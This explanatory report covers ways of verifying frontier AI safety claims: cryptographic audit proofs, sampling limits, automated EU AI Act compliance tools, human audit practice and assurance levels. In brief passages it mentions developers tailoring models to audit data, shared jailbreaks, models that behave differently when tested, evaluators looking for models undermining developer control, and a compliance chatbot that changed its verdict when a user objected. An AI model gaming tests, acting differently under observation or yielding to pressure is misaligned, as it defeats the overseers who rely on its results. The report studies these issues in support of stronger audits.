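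The proofs in these experiments were all correct, but the developer had the audit data before it committed to its model, so it could tailor the model to those data. Partial knowledge of the audit data was enough in some experiments, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the manipulation.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were described in too little detail for a firm verdict, but their designers had suggested using public test data, which would make them vulnerable. The main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than a chatbot, and the results for neural networks are preliminary, so they do not show how far a developer could push the trick with a frontier model. Developers of frontier models face a similar temptation, since a language model trained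 on a public test's questions will often score higher than its abilities warrant.

Earlier schemes certify that a model does well on one fixed set of cases. Under the corrected definition, Luck and colleagues require a conclusion about the whole population from which the cases come. Let *t* be the highest true error rate the auditor will accept, and δ a margin for sampling error. The auditor passes a model if its measured error rate is at most *t* + δ. The audit is complete if a model with a true error rate of *t* or less will very probably pass, and sound if a model with a true error rate above *t* + 2δ will very probably fail, however the developer built it. A model between those two rates may pass or fail, because a limited sample cannot separate rates that are very close.

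To meet this definition, Luck and colleagues mainly change the order of events. The developer must commit to its model before the auditor draws test cases at random from the population, so the model cannot depend on which cases are drawn. The developer then proves its score on those cases. Auditors can keep using existing proof systems and commitments, with little new cryptography.

The test data are the expensive part. The developer normally sees the cases during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones next time. Luck and colleagues mention that the auditor could instead hide the cases with further cryptography or audit continuously on requests from real users. For a biology safeguard, fresh data would mean paying specialists to write and label thousands of dangerous requests for each audit, and then keeping those requests from people who might misuse them. Fresh data also can't be used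 to check claims about how a developer trained its model, such as a promise to protect the privacy of people in the training data, because the developer chooses the training data.

### How much fresh samples can show

With fresh and independent cases, the auditor can calculate how far to trust the measured rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the measured rate on *n* cases differs from the true rate by δ or more with a probability of at most

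2e^(−2nδ²).

For 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, 2nδ² is 2 × 10,000 × 0.02² = 8, and 2e⁻⁸ is about 0.0007. The probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than 2 points is therefore about 0.07%.

A margin of 2 points is wide for a claim of 99%. Suppose the auditor is willing to accept a true failure rate of 1%. Under the corrected definition, a classifier passes if it misses at most 3% of the 10,000 requests. The auditor can then conclude only that its true failure rate is 5% or less, so the pass supports a claim that the safeguard blocks at least 95% of requests. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests, so 40,000 would support a claim of 97%. With a margin of a tenth of a point, the pass would support 98.8%, but the auditor would need 4 million requests. At Solberg's price the proofs would cost about $256,000, and finding people to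 write that many requests would probably be impractical.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true failure rate, so its bound is looser than it needs to be when failures are rare. An auditor who finds no failures can calculate a tighter bound. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero failures in 3,000 trials therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.1%, so a safeguard with that record could still let through 100 of the next 100,000 dangerous requests.

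These uncertainties are much larger than the cryptographic ones. Solberg calculates that Sable's soundness error is 2⁻¹⁰³, about 1 in 10³¹, while the auditor in the last example accepts a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong about the failure rate. A company that advertises a "mathematically proved" safety score encourages customers to believe that the failure rate is as certain as the proof.

### Hostile users

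All these calculations assume that future requests come from the same population as the test cases and that requests are independent of each other. These assumptions are reasonable for insurance claims, most of which come from people who are not studying the model. But attackers who find a universal jailbreak can reuse and share it, which breaks both assumptions.

If a phrasing that defeats the safeguard appeared in one of every million requests in the auditor's population, a random sample of 10,000 requests would miss it 99% of the time. If somebody then posted the phrasing online, it could appear in half of all dangerous requests within a week. The auditor's estimate would then be useless for the new population of requests, even though it was correct for the one sampled.

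An auditor worried about such attackers would do better to hire skilled people to break the safeguard. A proof could still confirm that the committed classifier withstood every logged attempt. It could not show that the testers were skilled or had enough time, and it would not expose a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### The rule and its purpose

Somebody has to write a rule as an exact computation before anyone can prove that a model complies with it. Baker and colleagues note that even if a verifier can confirm that a model scores below some limit on a risk test, showing that the limit addresses the policy concern takes a separate analysis. If the purpose is to prevent harmful capabilities, for example, a maximum score on a particular benchmark may serve it badly. Baker and colleagues recommend that technical experts, policymakers and the people affected work out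 such rules together. Where nobody can target the danger precisely, they recommend setting conservative thresholds and revising them as understanding improves.

Baker and colleagues' plan for coverage also uses much more than proofs. A verifier must confirm that a developer's declared models are compliant and that it has no large undeclared ones. To check for undeclared models, they would account for the use of large computing clusters, with devices that monitor the traffic between chips or the power the chips draw. They add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, partly because these need less new technology. They were writing about states that might cheat each other. An auditor of a single company would need less, but would still have to ask employees which systems exist.

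A proof could contribute more under some current and proposed laws than others. If a developer's framework promises that a named classifier will score at least 99% on a named test, a proof can establish whether it did, and an Illinois auditor could use the result directly. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would require benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to write that as a computation. To make compliance machine-checkable, legislators would have to replace that requirement with a numerical threshold, which would give developers good reason to train their models to reach it.

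## Tests of automated compliance tools

Legislators rarely write safety rules in the exact form needed for a proof. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness. Some software is designed to apply such rules as written. It uses a developer's documents or answers to questions about a system to assess what the law requires or whether the system complies. Researchers have tested several of these tools, mostly on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software.

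Auditors could check many more claims in the same time if the tools work, but tools whose output is merely plausible will make it easier to produce documents that look like evidence of compliance.

### Finding out which rules apply

The simplest tools are online checkers that tell a company what duties it has under the AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 of them, including one from the European Commission. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as model documentation. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao and colleagues devised six hypothetical AI systems, ranging from a spam filter to a workplace emotion recognition system, which the Act prohibits. They answered the eight questionnaires for each system and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

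Ten of the 12 tools covered the articles that define prohibited and high-risk systems. Only four or five covered each of the articles on the duties of developers of high-risk systems, such as managing risks, governing data, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. Nine tools covered the definition of the most capable general-purpose models, and six covered the safety duties that apply to them. A few multiple-choice answers can establish whether a product screens job applicants but not whether the developer tested it well, so the tools help least with assessing the quality of compliance.

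Some tools also got the risk category wrong. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the Act's ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places. A chatbot running on GPT-4o wrongly classified a high-risk system as prohibited, but classified it correctly when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed a system's category from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right in that case, but a company that wanted a less strict category could object in the same way.

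None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. If a company misunderstands a question, or deliberately misreads it, the report will describe its system inaccurately. Tao and colleagues warn that as polished compliance documents become easier to produce, third-party auditors may find inaccuracies harder to detect. They did not work out a legally correct answer for every report, so their study is better evidence of what the tools leave out than of how often they are wrong.

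*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 110 questions about the AI Act, each with up to five points that a correct answer must contain. Five of the systems were assistants that companies and a university lab had built for regulatory work, and three were general-purpose systems. Only two of the five specialist assistants beat all three general ones. On the standard version of the test, the share of questions with every point right ranged from 63% to 90%. Yet the answers were judged professional and clear in 99% of the ratings of tone, so a reader without legal training would be unlikely to notice an error from the way an answer sounds.

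An AI model graded the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with it on all 50 judgements in a sample. Even if the sample had been fully random, that result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a disagreement rate of nearly 6%. A bigger worry is the answer key, which one person wrote and a second reviewed. One question asks whether a system that only structures or deduplicates information for a listed high-risk use is itself high-risk. The correct answer according to the key is a clear "no", so the usual answer, "not necessarily", failed. But the Act's exemption for narrow tasks does not cover systems that profile people, a point made in one of the test's own sample conversations, so the hedged answer is arguably better. Virgolin and colleagues concede that such failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

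The answer key also followed the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. An amending law with new deadlines came into force on 27 July, while the challenge was still running, so an assistant could have lost marks for applying the current law.

### Agreeing with experts

An auditor must also apply the law to evidence. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) tested whether language models can do this. The researchers had an AI model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as credit scoring or exam proctoring software, and steered two-thirds of them towards breaking a particular article of the Act. Three annotators from a legally trained team of six rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's rating with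 the median human rating.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest overall. It was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A model that always answered 3 would have been within one point of only 54% of the individual human ratings, so Gemini's result is probably not an artefact of a forgiving scale. The researchers also calculated a weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

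κ = 1 − D/E.

Here *D* is the average squared difference between the model's ratings and the medians, and *E* is the average expected if the same ratings were paired at random. Gemini scored 0.863 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

OpenAI's o3 mini scored 0.624. It rated 54% of excerpts more favourably than the median expert and under 2% less favourably. Overrating compliance is the worse error for an auditor, because it lets faults pass. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but its agreement with the experts fell.

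The annotators agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic for several raters, was 0.651. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict annotator and one unusually lenient one, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. One excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5, the median, would count as exactly right, although one of the three trained annotators thought the system very unlikely to comply.

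The median of three ratings is steadier than any single rating, so a competent reader will tend to agree with it more closely than individual readers agree with one another. The difference between 0.863 and 0.651 therefore does not show that Gemini judges compliance better than the experts do. Where experts disagree, a high score shows that a model's ratings are close to the experts' median, which may be wrong.

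The excerpts were also fictional, and each concerned a single article. The models had to judge whether the described system complied, but did not have to check whether the description was true. Real assessments involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators, and a developer could write its documents to get a favorable judgment from the model assessing them. The revised version of February 2026 still covers only models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may well score higher, but higher scores would not resolve the annotators' disagreements.

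An AI judge's agreement with experts is even weaker evidence of its accuracy when the experts approve of nearly everything. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested TERE4AI, a tool that reads a system's documentation, determines its risk category and lists requirements for it. Five experts in AI ethics, none of them lawyers, rated 37 of the requirements, as did an AI judge. The judge agreed with the majority of experts that all 37 were correct, but a judge that rated everything highly would have done the same. On clarity, a judge that rated everything highly would have matched the experts on 35 requirements, while the AI judge matched them on 31.

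The experts did disagree about the risk category of a medical imaging tool. TERE4AI had classified it as high-risk. Three experts agreed, one thought the tool was prohibited, and one could not tell. An audit cannot start until the category is settled, because it determines which duties the auditor should check.

### The same verdict for different reasons

The AI judge in the TERE4AI study also approved or rejected each batch of requirements inside the tool. It rejected three of the 14 batches in the sample. Using the experts' guideline, the same model then gave passing marks for correctness and completeness to all nine sampled requirements from those three batches. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because one bad item can cause a batch to fail, but an auditor who saw only one result could easily misread it.

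Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, measured how consistent AI graders are when they repeat the same task. Four older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, checked 320 synthetic texts, such as performance reviews, against written rules. Each model checked each text 90 times, for a total of 115,200 evaluations. The pass-or-fail verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time.

The graders' reasons were much less stable than their verdicts. Software extracted the main evidence from each explanation and measured how often the most common version appeared. When a grader checked for a required phrase, it gave the same evidence 99% of the time. When it checked whether a text was within 200 words, the most common word count appeared in only 19% of runs. A grader might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. When it judged whether a career statement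 sounded "action-oriented", the most common evidence appeared in 35% of runs.

If an AI grader cites different word counts when it checks the same text again, that is a clear fault, because at most one count can be right. Changing reasons matter less for tone, because two careful reviewers could quote different phrases to support the same view. Shergadwala did not measure whether the verdicts were correct, and a grader can repeat the same wrong verdict 90 times. But changing reasons make an audit harder to review, because rerunning the check would reproduce the verdict without the evidence originally cited for it. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything countable and AI graders only for questions of meaning and style.

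When several AI graders assess the same system, researchers usually average out the graders' differences. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes treating disagreement as a sign that compliance is uncertain and sending those cases to a person. This could direct scarce experts to the hard cases, but it would miss any error that all the graders share.

### Writing the law as code

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, translated the AI Act's technical articles into 43 automatic checks that run before, during and after a system's release. They tried the checks on two companies' systems, a high-risk advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing text, and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The checks reproduced all eight manual findings on the chatbot and all four on the generator. The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours, while the automated one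 took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software flagged.

The checks were especially useful for detecting changes. The chatbot drew its answers from a library of 84,000 documents, which the company rebuilt every week without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks, the rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The software detected the first rebuild by comparing a digital fingerprint of the library with the one from the last assessment. A yearly audit could easily miss such drift. A similar check could alert an auditor that a developer had changed its biology classifier since the last test.

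To deal with the word "appropriate", Paul and Nandy make the company declare a number. The required pass rate on a robustness test is

τ = max(*f*, *b* − δ),

where *b* is the rate the developer claimed in its documentation, δ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and *f* is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose a developer claimed that its safeguard blocks 99% of attacks, and the minimum is 95%. If it tolerates a drop of 2 points, the threshold is 97%, and a safeguard that now blocks 96% fails. If it tolerates 4 points, the same safeguard passes. The software records all three numbers and their sources, so an auditor can challenge them, but it has no way to determine which tolerance is right.

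The chatbot's owner reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, and the software flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. Whether 50 is too few depends on what "detect" means. If 5% of answers are bad, a reviewer needs to read 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, so 50 is nearly enough. Estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points may require reading about 370. Both rules are easy to program, but someone first has to decide which one the software should apply.

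Matching a manual audit is also a limited test. The comparison would not reveal a fault that both methods missed, and both sets of findings depend on how people interpreted a new law. Paul and Nandy do not report how many false alarms the reviewers had to clear. The 18 hours do not include the time a company would first need to adapt the checks and set the thresholds. Someone must also have already decided whether the system is high-risk, and the checks do not cover organisational duties such as quality management.

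### Can compliance be computed?

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that compliance will have to become computational because AI systems now combine many models and datasets and change constantly, so a manual assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. They imagine an "Inspector" program that continually looks for breaches and a "Mechanic" program that repairs them. To test an Inspector's reliability, researchers would collect complete snapshots of AI systems, have experts label the breaches, and measure how often the program misses breaches or raises false alarms.

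The argument depends on the experts' labels being right. Marino and Lane acknowledge the objection that compliance is "not binary", and that real grey areas would threaten the project. They also note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure some of the law's central concepts, such as bias. The credit scoring excerpt that received ratings of 1, 5 and 5 suggests that grey areas exist, at least for now.

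Supporters of automation can reply that courts have barely begun to interpret the AI Act, and that technical standards may eventually replace "appropriate" with a number. They can also point out that a human auditor who calls a system's robustness appropriate has chosen a threshold too, perhaps without writing it down, while code at least makes the choice visible. This is a good argument for recording thresholds, but it does not show that software can set them. Standards may well settle how accurate a medical device must be, but are less likely to settle whether a frontier model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

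Even a perfect Inspector would need complete information. Marino and Lane warn that if the input omits a relevant fact, the program may pass a system that breaks the law. A cryptographic proof would not reveal the omission either.

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking and protecting the integrity of information, sets sensible limits on these methods, which use logic to produce evidence that a machine can check. They can show that a developer has met a precisely stated technical duty, but cannot replace evidence about organisation, procedures and human oversight. The tests of compliance tools suggest much the same division between software and people. Software is good at collecting evidence, repeating exact checks and detecting changes to a system, but people still have to classify the system, set the thresholds and weigh evidence about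 how the organisation works. Under the Illinois law, for example, a program could compare every new release with the developer's written promises throughout the year, but the auditor would still have to check whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

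## How a human auditor reaches a judgement of quality

The developer in the running example claims that its biology safeguard blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests. Auditing that claim requires human judgement at every step.

### Claim, criterion and scope

The auditor first decides what the claim means. "Blocks" could mean that the user gets no answer, or only that the answer leaves out the most dangerous details. "Requests" may or may not include a harmless-looking question that is one step of a dangerous plan. A proof starts from definitions like these, but the auditor has to choose them, preferably to match how customers and officials will understand the claim.

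*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls for assessments to centre on specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. An auditor might restate the 99% claim like this: "From September to November, on every channel where anyone could use the model, the classifier stopped at least 99% of requests whose answers would have given real help to someone building a biological weapon." This version makes it much clearer what would count as evidence against the claim.

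An auditor who checks adherence can take the criterion from the developer's framework or the law, but one who judges adequacy may have to choose the criterion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough. They recommend registering the questions, measures and pass marks before testing begins, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark to fit the result.

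The choice of scope can make an accurate audit misleading. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it stood for the whole, and describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the flagship product and misses an internal version of the model that has no classifier.
- An engineer relaxes the classifier's threshold after the test.
- Each component is safe alone but the combination is not, as when a classifier that reads one message at a time passes ten innocent-looking parts of a dangerous plan.
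- The public product is secure but the stored weights are not, so a thief could run the model without any classifier.

An audit team cannot examine everything in a few weeks, so it has to judge which omissions could change its conclusion. It also needs the freedom to widen the scope if it finds something worrying.

### Gathering evidence

Auditors describe technical access by how much of the model they can see. Most outside evaluators get black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal computations, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights. To test a safeguard, an auditor also needs to switch it off and see how the model answers without it.

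In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) sort evidence about the organisation into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show who is supposed to be in charge. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether the required steps took place. Operational sources include interviews and meetings, where an auditor can learn how people actually work. Technical sources include system logs, test results and the models themselves. An auditor with only structural sources could confirm that a safety committee exists but might not learn whether it has ever delayed a release.

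Current standards for evaluators do not guarantee all of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

The auditor might next rerun the developer's 1,000 test prompts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, points out that this requires a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Suppose the safeguard now blocks 986 prompts instead of 990. Sampling chance can't explain the difference, as it easily could if the prompts were a fresh random sample, because the prompts are the same. The auditor therefore has to look for another cause, such as randomness in the model's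 answers, a change of version, or a scorer who was generous with borderline cases. Generous scoring would matter far more than the four prompts, because it could have affected the whole test.

Rerunning a badly designed test reproduces its flaws, so to judge construct validity the auditor has to compare the prompts with what an attacker would need. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a pathogen test that may measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. In the running example, biologists on the audit team could identify the steps where an attacker is most likely to get stuck, and sort the prompts accordingly. They might find that 900 of the 1,000 prompts ask for alarming but easily available facts, and that the safeguard blocks all of them. The safeguard could then score 99% overall while letting through 10 of the 100 prompts about the hard steps. The developer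 would have reported the score correctly, even though those 100 prompts are the most useful to an attacker. Picking them out takes knowledge of laboratory work, and two biologists may disagree about some of them.

The auditor should also attack the safeguard with new prompts. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent, since a developer could use it to prepare for the next audit. They also want auditors to test safeguards against strong attacks, because the failure of a weak attack is little evidence that a safeguard works.

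Interviews can uncover what nobody wrote down. An engineer may know that a new product ran without the classifier for its first week. Homewood and colleagues observe that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements, have a financial stake in a release, or doubt that speaking up would change anything. An auditor can interview people privately and put the same question to several departments, but must still judge whether matching answers reflect the facts or were rehearsed.

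An auditor who reads only what the developer offers will probably confirm the developer's claim, so the auditor also has to look for contrary evidence and decide when to stop looking. The auditor can start by asking what records would exist if the claim were false, such as incident reports or logs of users who got an answer after several blocked attempts. To test completeness, the auditor can compare the developer's list of channels with records kept for another purpose, such as bills or lists of contractor accounts. This comparison might have exposed the contractor chats that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover.

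### Weighing the evidence and writing the conclusion

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, grades safeguards on four levels. At the lowest level, the safeguard exists. At the second, someone has reviewed its design and checked that the model has no way around it. At the third, measured results meet thresholds fixed in advance, even at the pessimistic end of their margins of error. At the highest, an independent party has verified those results.

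By this standard, the developer's score of 990 out of 1,000 would not support its claim. The lower end of the margin of error is about 98.2%, below the 99% threshold, so the safeguard would stay on the second level. The ladder helps prevent overclaiming, but it does not help anyone choose the threshold.

The auditor's view of adequacy will depend partly on the developer's other defences. A block rate of 90% on the hard steps may be tolerable if the developer bans users after a few blocked requests and they cannot easily open new accounts. It looks much worse if opening a new account takes two minutes. The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes to look for in a developer's reasoning at this stage, which auditors can also make, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence or assuming that attackers will overlook simple tricks.

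The auditor might write: "The safeguard blocked 99% of the developer's test requests, but only 90% of those that our biologists judged most useful to an attacker. We examined the app and the programming interface from September to November. The developer did not give us access to its internal tools. We do not consider the claim supported." Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft and put its objections on record, but leave the conclusion to the auditor. They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason.

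An audit report should distinguish a safeguard that failed from one the auditor could not examine. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-point rating in which the lowest point means inadequate access, and the next means adequate access but a failure to meet the industry's baseline expectations. If any stage of a system's life gets the lowest rating, so does the whole system, however well the other stages score.

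### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors offer two standard levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to make it unlikely that they have missed a material error, one big enough to affect a reader's decisions. They then give a positive opinion, such as that the accounts are fairly presented. Limited assurance takes less work, often mainly enquiries and comparisons of figures, and the auditor concludes only that they have found nothing to suggest a material error. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and neither level guarantees that the accounts are free of fraud.

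For the biology safeguard, a limited-assurance conclusion would be "we found nothing to suggest that it blocks less than 99%", and a reasonable-assurance conclusion would be "in our opinion, it blocks at least 99%". A hurried reader could take them to mean the same thing, although an auditor might reach the first after only a week of reading documents.

Accountants can usually express materiality as a sum of money. An AI safety auditor has no common unit for comparing a channel that is not covered with a slightly inflated score, so deciding which errors are material requires a judgement about risk.

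### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues adapted these ideas into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes all the access given at the levels below it. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the developer's word | What the auditor can conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents; key staff | Heavy; most statements taken at face value | One system has no glaring faults | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
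| AAL-2, moderate: months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; sample logs; records of computing use and incidents; staff in several departments | Moderate; conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, but the auditor assumes that samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving | The company did what it says in the areas examined, without negligence or cherry-picked results | Faults outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
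| AAL-3, high: several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | Low; the auditor assumes that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The findings very probably hold for the whole company, with no large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
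| AAL-4, very high: continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Minimal | The claims hold even if a well-funded company tries hard to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion; undiscovered flaws in cryptography |

In the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1, the auditors report that after three weeks they "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is the negative wording used in limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call such an engagement an audit. In their sample conclusion for AAL-2, which is worded positively, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

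An AAL-1 auditor of the biology safeguard could re-run the 1,000 prompts and try some attacks, but would mostly have to trust the developer's list of channels. An AAL-2 auditor would check that the tested model is the one customers use, but would find a channel the safeguard doesn't cover only if it fell within the sample. An AAL-3 auditor would watch all deployments and could investigate anything unusual. Only AAL-4 is meant for readers who suspect the company of serious and skilful deception, such as rival states that want to verify a treaty.

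Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with large investments, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

### Progress since January 2026

The main advance has been in access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for "embedded" assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors as a low-tech way to do the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need.

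Embedded evaluators can compare what the developer tells them with what they see. Remote evaluators may have to test a copy of an internal system, and it is hard to verify that the copy matches the original. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a model's final version, shortly before release, come too late for dangers that arise while the developer uses the model internally. Such tests also miss faults in the developer's procedures, such as monitors that do not cover every deployment.

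After two short pilots earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving it to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have access and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

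OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. One of the four, Apollo Research, describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control.

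These arrangements go well beyond AAL-1, and a lasting presence inside the company is one requirement of AAL-3. But AAL-3 also requires white-box access to every model, authority to examine any decision, and records of computing use complete enough to expose a secret training run. A four-month project with agreed limits does not provide that, and no developer appears to have hosted a full AAL-3 audit yet. The faster cryptographic proofs of 2026 help with one technical part of AAL-4.

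### Checking a developer against its own framework

Homewood and colleagues examine a narrower exercise, the compliance review, in which an outsider checks only a developer's adherence to its own safety framework. They identify six design choices and suggest three packages, which companies can mix:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the "Big Four" accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
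| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the promises as written | Turn the main promises into a short list of controls | Use a detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Only that a review took place | Overall result to the public, summary to key customers and officials | Summary to the public, details to key customers and officials |
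| Response to failure | Delay nothing | Delay some releases or other steps until a few key areas comply | The same, with more key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Yearly | Yearly |

The minimalist package would let a company fail its review, release its next model on schedule and tell the public only that a review had taken place. Homewood and colleagues suggest it as a realistic starting point for companies new to reviews. Its low cost and low security risk may attract developers, but it would give outsiders almost no assurance.

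How much judgement a reviewer exercises depends on the method. A developer may promise in its framework that a safeguard, such as a classifier, will "remain effective". It could turn this promise into controls by requiring a named owner for the classifier, a weekly test of it, and a route for reporting failures. The reviewer then answers yes or no for each control. This makes reviews more consistent, but every answer could be yes even if the weekly test is too easy. Homewood and colleagues also consider grading each process on a five-point scale of maturity, from improvised to continually improved. A developer could score well for a mature process that runs the wrong test.

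Vague promises are hard to audit by any method. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause in Anthropic's 2025 framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input", a promise it could hardly break. They would replace such clauses with conditional commitments that specify when the company must consult an expert. They also want reviewers to list the promises that were too vague to check. That list might be one of the most useful parts of a review, since it would show the public where a pass gives no information about the company's conduct.

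The Frontier Model Forum describes three other purposes for which developers already use outside assessors: to confirm the developer's own work, to test its conclusions with different methods, and to supply skills or staff that the developer lacks. Confirmation can involve re-running tests, reviewing their design, or examining the argument from the results to a decision. Each of these checks has blind spots. A reviewer who only reads a test's design will not notice errors in how it was run. A reviewer of the overall argument sees how the developer intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they perform.

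An assessor who supplies extra skills or staff is mostly helping the developer, and may not be evaluating any safety claim. When a developer's safety report mentions an outside organisation, readers therefore need to know whether it evaluated safety claims, supplied skills or staff, or both. The Forum represents the companies being assessed, and it presents its account as a description of current practice that sets no standard members must meet.

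### How far to trust the judgement

Auditors who disagree about whether the biology safeguard is good enough can at least publish their reasons, so that other experts can see where they differ. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing models by their behaviour, suggests that governments should demand only assurances that current methods can support. An auditor following this advice might confirm the 90% figure but decline to call it adequate. That would be honest, but it would leave the developer, by default, to decide whether to release the model.

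Few organisations have all the necessary skills. When Homewood and colleagues compared types of reviewer in 2025, they rated the Big Four accounting firms highly for managing risk and handling secrets but low for AI expertise. Evaluation firms had the AI expertise but no experience of compliance reviews. Mixed teams could combine these skills, and Anthropic has engaged METR, the biosecurity specialists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But when firms share the work, each may assume that another has checked a difficult point. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to be responsible for the whole audit, though an accountant in that role would have to rely on a biologist's opinion without being able to judge it.

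Krywko reports that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor daily changes in the system. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

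Auditors can also state the conditions under which a conclusion holds. The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School lists changes that may require it to reassess a product, including a new model version, altered instructions to the model, different safety controls and a new intended use. An auditor could likewise limit a conclusion about the biology safeguard to a named classifier, a stated threshold and listed channels, and say that it lapses if any of these change.

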